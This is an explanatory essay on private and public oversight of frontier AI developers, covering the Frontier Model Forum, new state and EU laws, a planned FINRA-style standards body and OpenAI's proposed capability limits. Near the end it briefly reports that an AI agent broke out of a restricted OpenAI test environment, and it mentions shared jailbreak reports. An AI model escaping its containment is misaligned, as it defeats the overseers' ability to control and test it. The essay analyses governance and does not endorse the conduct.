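GIFCT's critics worried mainly that companies would remove lawful speech based on a shared judgement that nobody could contest. A defender of the FMF can reply that it has no equivalent of the hash database. When one member reports a jailbreak, the others fix their own models, and no one's post is removed. Members can also ignore the FMF's reports. On this view, the argument against content cartels doesn't apply, and strict oversight would only slow down useful work.

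This is largely right for reports about flaws in models. It is less convincing for threats, because members may also share information about suspected attackers. The Just Security article cites a think tank's suggestions for what companies could share to fight distillation, including account indicators and "hashed prompts". Suppose one company wrongly marks a security researcher's account as part of a copying campaign, and four others block the researcher too. Like a user whose video matches a bad GIFCT hash, the researcher would be unable to tell who made the original mistake. There is no evidence that FMF members block users in this way, and Meserole's account suggests that they hadn't got that far, but they should set up a way to appeal before they do.

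Anthropic admitted that the filter it trained after Amazon's finding also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. If all six companies tightened their filters after one warning, a legitimate user might be unable to get the same kind of help from any of them. This harm is milder than the removal of evidence of a war crime, but the companies impose it on people who have no say.

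### How voluntary advice becomes a rule

The more serious objection is that advice from the leading developers may not stay voluntary. There are already some examples.

Company frameworks began as voluntary documents. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, including all six FMF members, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI signed that September, made publishing one a legal duty for large developers. The FMF isn't solely responsible for the spread of these frameworks, because individual companies wrote the first ones and governments encouraged others to follow.

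SB 53 also gives industry practice a direct role. Each large developer must explain how its framework takes account of national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't name the FMF, but an association of six leading developers is an obvious place to look for a consensus. A developer must also comply with the framework it publishes, so if it copies a threshold from an FMF report into that framework, California can enforce the threshold against it.

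A formal American standard is also being developed. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a project at INCITS, an accredited standards developer, to write a framework for managing the unique risks of frontier AI. Meserole publicly supported the project and was due to moderate a conference session about it. In its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the FMF had already urged NIST to treat frontier frameworks as a distinct tool.

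The INCITS project may improve matters. It invites academics, officials and civil society to take part, and ANSI's accreditation rules require a balance of interests and a way to appeal. Outsiders would therefore have more rights in the setting of the formal standard than in the writing of the FMF reports that feed into it. The companies would still have an advantage, because they can pay staff to attend and will arrive with their own draft.

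The rating scale could gain official force sooner. Anthropic wanted a common scale partly because "governments have no agreed-upon standard for when to act". If officials adopt the FMF's version, a score the industry designed could help determine whether the government restricts one of the industry's products.

No court seems to have relied on an FMF document yet, but American courts treat an industry's customs as evidence of reasonable care, though they can decide that following those customs wasn't enough. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges that sank in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, even though most other tugs had none either. An FMF practice could therefore help someone sue a company that ignored it, but following the practice wouldn't fully protect a company from liability.

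These examples change which of the demands on GIFCT make sense for the FMF:

| Demand on GIFCT | How well it applies to the FMF |
|---|---|
| Publish figures on how companies use the shared system | Fully, since totals reveal no jailbreaks |
| Let an independent auditor check a sample | Well, since an auditor could see whether companies fixed reported flaws and respected the limits on use |
| Give users an appeal | Only if members act on shared information about accounts |
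| Give outsiders a vote or a right to a reply | Weakly for warnings about flaws, strongly for thresholds and rating scales |
| Keep governments from steering decisions | Weakly, since no government has a formal role |

### What the new laws reach

A second defence of the FMF is that outsiders no longer need to supervise it because its members are now regulated by law. SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all cover developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

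| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | Due in January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

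The two state laws place their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish their safety rules and report serious incidents. California also protects employees who report catastrophic risks, which partly makes up for the FMF's lack of a whistleblower policy in its first year. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Five FMF members signed and Meta refused, although the Act still applies to Meta.

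This is an improvement on 2023, and GIFCT's founders faced nothing like it when they set up their database. A member that breaks its own published rules now risks a lawsuit or a fine, and leaving the FMF wouldn't remove that risk.

But these laws apply to companies that develop models. The FMF doesn't develop any, so the laws don't require it to explain why it recommended a threshold or to disclose what members shared through its private channel. A jailbreak that a member finds before anyone uses it would usually fall outside California's definition of a reportable incident, which mostly concerns actual harm. The laws also do little about a weak common standard. If all six companies adopt the same lax threshold, California can hold each of them to it, but no one has to justify the choice.

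*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy paper, rejects this division of labour. It proposes that government agencies set hazard levels for AI, as the Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities, and that independent examiners work inside the companies. Under that plan the FMF could still pass on warnings and advise on tests, but it would lose much of its influence over what counts as dangerous.

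Some supporters of industry standards also want binding law. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for dangers in its models, called for industry-wide safety standards in July 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards*). Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that strong regulation should eventually contain such rules and apply them equally to all frontier developers. Anthropic is also one of three FMF members that reportedly plan a separate standards body (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

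## Binding rules and public supervision: the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had helped to found the FMF, began planning a second body with a stronger role, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms, but FINRA works under a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

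### From a federal plan to a private one

The idea came from a proposal that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published on 14 July 2026. He wanted a US-led body that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit a model up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had proved effective.

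Within days the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, and officials later drafted an executive order. Stan reports that the order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, two of the industry's most powerful executives, had opposed new rules. Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body, according to Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved, according to 李's Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

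OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The name and most of the details come from unnamed people familiar with the plan, so they may change. As reported in September, SAFA would:

- support outside testing of models before release
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
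- spell out how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made
- certify independent auditors

The working group was still discussing whether SAFA should run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already tests some models, but some in the group doubted that it had the resources to keep up. SAFA's enforcement powers and membership rules were also unsettled.

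The candidates for SAFA's senior posts included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, chief executive of the evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list. Well-known people would help SAFA gain trust, but some would have conflicts of interest. METR, for example, might want SAFA to certify it as an auditor while Barnes was advising SAFA.

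SAFA would decide which models need evaluation. The planners did not expect it to cover Meta or most developers of open models at first, though it could do so later if their models became capable enough. This initial exclusion weakens the suspicion that the three companies mainly want to burden their competitors. But a company could still help write the threshold that determines whether its competitors need testing.

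SAFA's work would overlap with the FMF's, since the FMF already publishes advice on testing and thresholds. But there is a good reason to keep the FMF's private warnings separate. A company that finds a flaw in its own model will be less willing to report it if the same organisation can use the report to punish it. The FMF could therefore continue to pass on warnings while SAFA set standards and checked whether companies met them. Someone who had worked with the FMF was sceptical about adding another body, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create institutions to respond to public worry.

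### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private nonprofit funded by fees from the firms it regulates, much as GIFCT and the FMF are funded by their members. But federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the American public to belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only one. A brokerage that dislikes FINRA's rules can't resign and keep doing the same business, or withhold its fees to pressure the staff.

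FINRA's board includes people from the industry, but the public members must outnumber them. FINRA files its proposed rules with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and must approve most of the important ones before they take effect. The SEC can also change or delete an existing rule. By law, FINRA's rules may not restrict competition more than the aims of securities law require, so a small firm can object that a proposal mainly protects large ones.

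Firms that break the rules face fines, suspension or expulsion. The case of Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage that handled many trades in very cheap stocks, illustrates the procedure.

1. In 2019 FINRA's enforcement staff filed a complaint accusing Alpine of misusing customers' money and securities, partly by charging a monthly account fee of $5,000.
2. A FINRA hearing panel ruled against Alpine in 2022. It ordered the firm's expulsion, about $2.3 million in repayments to customers and an end to the practices at issue.
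3. Alpine appealed to the National Adjudicatory Council, a FINRA committee with members from inside and outside the industry. The appeal put the expulsion on hold, but the order to stop the practices remained in force.
4. A firm that loses at this stage can appeal to the SEC, which can uphold, reduce or cancel the penalty.
5. A firm that loses there can go to a federal appeals court.

The case departed from this process in 2023, when FINRA's staff alleged that Alpine had violated the order more than 35,000 times and opened a fast-track proceeding. An expulsion in that proceeding would take effect immediately, before the SEC had reviewed it. Alpine went to court to stop the proceeding.

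### Why the court wanted public review first

In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine in the fast-track proceeding until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the deadline to request a review had passed. The court relied on the constitutional principle of private nondelegation, under which Congress may use a private organisation to help enforce the law, but a public agency must supervise it and keep the final say.

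FINRA could point out that Alpine would still have had a right to appeal to the SEC, but an expelled brokerage must stop trading immediately, and its customers and staff will leave. If the SEC cancels the expulsion a year later, there may be no firm left to readmit. For that year, a private body would in practice have had the final say on whether the company could exist.

The ruling was narrow. FINRA could continue with the proceeding and kept its power to fine firms and write rules, though one of the three judges wanted to halt the proceeding. The ruling was also preliminary, since the court decided only that Alpine was likely to win on this point. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025, which left the ruling in place.

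As a voluntary association, SAFA would probably fall outside this principle, because it would not exercise power given by Congress. That would change if a law made SAFA's approval a condition of releasing a model, as Hassabis proposed for the later stage of the federal plan. A refusal could then keep a developer out of the American market, and the developer could argue, as Alpine did, that a public agency must review the decision before it takes effect. The three companies can therefore do without a supervising agency only as long as SAFA has no legal power to block a release.

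### FINRA's features without the SEC

| Feature of FINRA | Could SAFA have it without a supervising agency? |
|---|---|
| Compulsory membership | No, because only a law can require it |
| A board on which public members outnumber the industry | Yes, but the founders might be able to change it later |
| Public approval of rules | No, though SAFA could publish drafts and answer comments |
| Fines | Yes, by contract, for companies that agree to them |
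| Expulsion | Yes, but an expelled company could still release models |
| Appeal to a public agency and then the courts | No, though private arbitrators could hear appeals |

Compulsory membership matters most, because fines and expulsion depend on it. Without it, a developer that SAFA fined $50 million could weigh the fine against the consequences of leaving. Leaving would hurt its reputation and perhaps drive away some customers, but it could still sell its models. Insurers or large corporate customers could make leaving more damaging by insisting on SAFA's approval, and a state could do the same by law. SAFA's standards would be strong candidates to count as "industry-consensus best practices" under California's SB 53.

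An independent board is the easiest feature to copy. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could give most of the votes to people with no stake in an AI company without anyone's permission. FINRA's arrangement is harder to undo, because FINRA must file changes to its bylaws with the SEC. SAFA's founders could get some of this protection by requiring the public members' consent to any change in the board's composition. But they would also have to commit their money for several years, or they could cut off funding to a board they no longer controlled.

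Even a majority of public members may not keep a board focused on public priorities. The Council on Foreign Relations article, by three specialists in technology policy, describes "composition drift" at FINRA, where the public members' own changing interests can pull the board away from those priorities. A former official who hopes to work for a developer next year may not represent the public in practice. SAFA could address part of this problem with waiting periods, which GIFCT's advisory committee lacked.

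Without public approval of the rules, nobody outside the industry could block a weak standard. Suppose SAFA required developers to report an incident only after it had caused a death. Critics of a comparable FINRA rule could ask the SEC to reject it, but critics of SAFA's rule could only submit comments. Companies' interests differ sharply from the public's on incident reporting, since a report can lead to bad publicity or a lawsuit.

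The lack of an appeal would hurt companies as well as the public. A start-up that failed SAFA's tests would want someone other than its competitors to review the result. Established companies would have reason to want this too, because a fair appeal makes it harder to accuse them of using safety rules to shut others out. In 1963 the Supreme Court let a Texas securities dealer sue the New York Stock Exchange under competition law after the exchange made its members cut their telephone lines to him without giving him reasons or a hearing. The SEC had no power at the time to review such a decision.

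### Should the industry start without the government?

Supporters of an industry body have two good practical arguments, the first of which is speed. The White House's order stalled, Congress has moved slowly, and the companies keep releasing stronger models. A private body could publish a common format for incident reports within months, and a later regulator could adopt it.

The second is expertise. Testing a frontier model takes a lot of computing power and experts in how such models behave, most of whom work for the companies. Hassabis argued that the body would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, partly so that it could hire the best of these experts. A public agency would face the same problem, because public agencies usually can't match the companies' pay.

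Critics object less to the standards than to who would control them. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg also criticised it, Stan reports. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails, and wrote that the dispute was about "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". That is a reasonable question, although Cohere competes with all three planners and so has a commercial interest in the answer, as Meta does.

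There is also evidence that the companies do not always keep their voluntary promises. The largest developers have weakened important safety commitments as their models have become more powerful, according to a Future of Life Institute report described in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so it is not a neutral examiner. It gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and several other developers failed. On these grades, the companies planning SAFA have better safety records than most of their competitors, but not good enough to justify asking the public to trust them.

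Industry funding also creates a problem for SAFA's plan to certify auditors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated those bonds, and the agencies gave many risky bonds high ratings. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares this to AI companies paying for their own evaluations. SAFA could make this conflict of interest worse, because the companies might pay both the auditor and the body that decides whether the auditor may keep working. An auditor that failed one of the founders' models would risk losing a client and perhaps its certificate.

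Under the article's remedy, only funders outside the industry would pay for defining what counts as safe, while the companies would pay for shared testing equipment that every evaluator can use. This would keep the companies' expertise and computing power available without letting them buy influence over the standard. Someone else would have to pay for the standard, though, and a government that would not sign an executive order may not want to. Foundations could cover the cost for a time, since writing a standard is much cheaper than running tests on a large model.

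Outside testers' access to models is another weak point. They usually see a model only if its developer agrees, one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement. SAFA's members could sign a contract that gave testers access to every model above a threshold, including models used only inside the company. This would improve on present practice without requiring an agency. However, a body with early access to all the leading models would be an obvious target for spies. Its tests might also produce information with military value, which a private organisation is badly placed to protect.

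Most Americans seem to want more than a private body. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% favoured immediate federal regulation. The poll doesn't show whether people would prefer SAFA to nothing while they wait. The best case for SAFA is as a temporary body whose standards and tests a public agency could later take over. But its existence could give Congress a reason to wait. The companies could reduce that risk by supporting a specific law when they launch SAFA, and by agreeing to hand over its powers over rules and penalties once an agency can take them.

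### Agreed limits on capability

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits on AI development, a more demanding proposal than common tests (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, developed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

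They want AI developers to agree on how far superintelligent AI may exceed people in ability. The limit could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

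OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which is a score of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the actual next words in a text the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, its perplexity is:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If it improves to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2, so a lower score means a better model. Perplexity takes little computation to measure and gives a single number. But the score depends on which text the testers choose and on whether the model saw that text in training. Two models with the same score can also differ greatly in what they can do, because one may have had more training in using tools or working on long tasks. To apply an agreed limit, someone would therefore have to choose the text, keep it secret and decide what else to measure.

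OpenAI did not propose a level for the first limit, nor did it say who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the agreement. These gaps matter more than they would in the FMF's exchange of warnings, because a developer that exceeds an agreed limit can take customers from those that respect it. If an FMF member keeps a warning to itself, the others are no worse off than if the exchange did not exist.

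The following figures are invented. They give one developer's profit, depending on what it and its only competitor do.

| | Competitor respects the limit | Competitor exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer respects the limit | 10 | 4 |
| Developer exceeds it | 15 | 6 |

Both developers earn more if both respect the limit than if both exceed it, yet each earns more by exceeding it, whatever the other does. If only one respects the limit, it earns 4, less than the 6 it would earn if there were no limit. This is why OpenAI argues that cautious developers need shared rules. In September an AI agent broke out of one of OpenAI's restricted test environments. Constantin reports that the company says it then paused training and testing of its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost".

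For the limit to hold in this example, the expected penalty for exceeding it must be greater than 5. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty itself must be greater than 10, which is as much as the developer earns by complying. A voluntary body would struggle to impose that penalty, because the developer could leave before paying. The developers could deposit the money with a third party in advance, so that a violator would lose it automatically. But they would still need inspectors with access to unreleased models, and GIFCT's failure to remove X suggests that companies are reluctant to punish one another.

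A limit would also have to cover nearly every developer that could exceed it. The FMF's warnings are useful even if only six companies share them, but a limit adopted by only those six would put them at a disadvantage against xAI or a Chinese developer. An American agency could bind companies that sell in the United States, but governments would have to agree on a worldwide limit. On 22 September, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, but they are still far from agreeing on a numerical limit.

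OpenAI accepts that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. That decision means weighing possible medical and scientific progress against the risk of losing control, and technical skill gives the companies no special right to make it. If the companies set a limit themselves, they would also be agreeing to hold back their products, which competition law may forbid. The bill introduced in Congress in July would let them jointly delay a model if they first notified the Justice Department. Notification is a much weaker check than the SEC approval FINRA needs for most of its important rules, even though a limit on superintelligence would affect far more people than a rule for stockbrokers.
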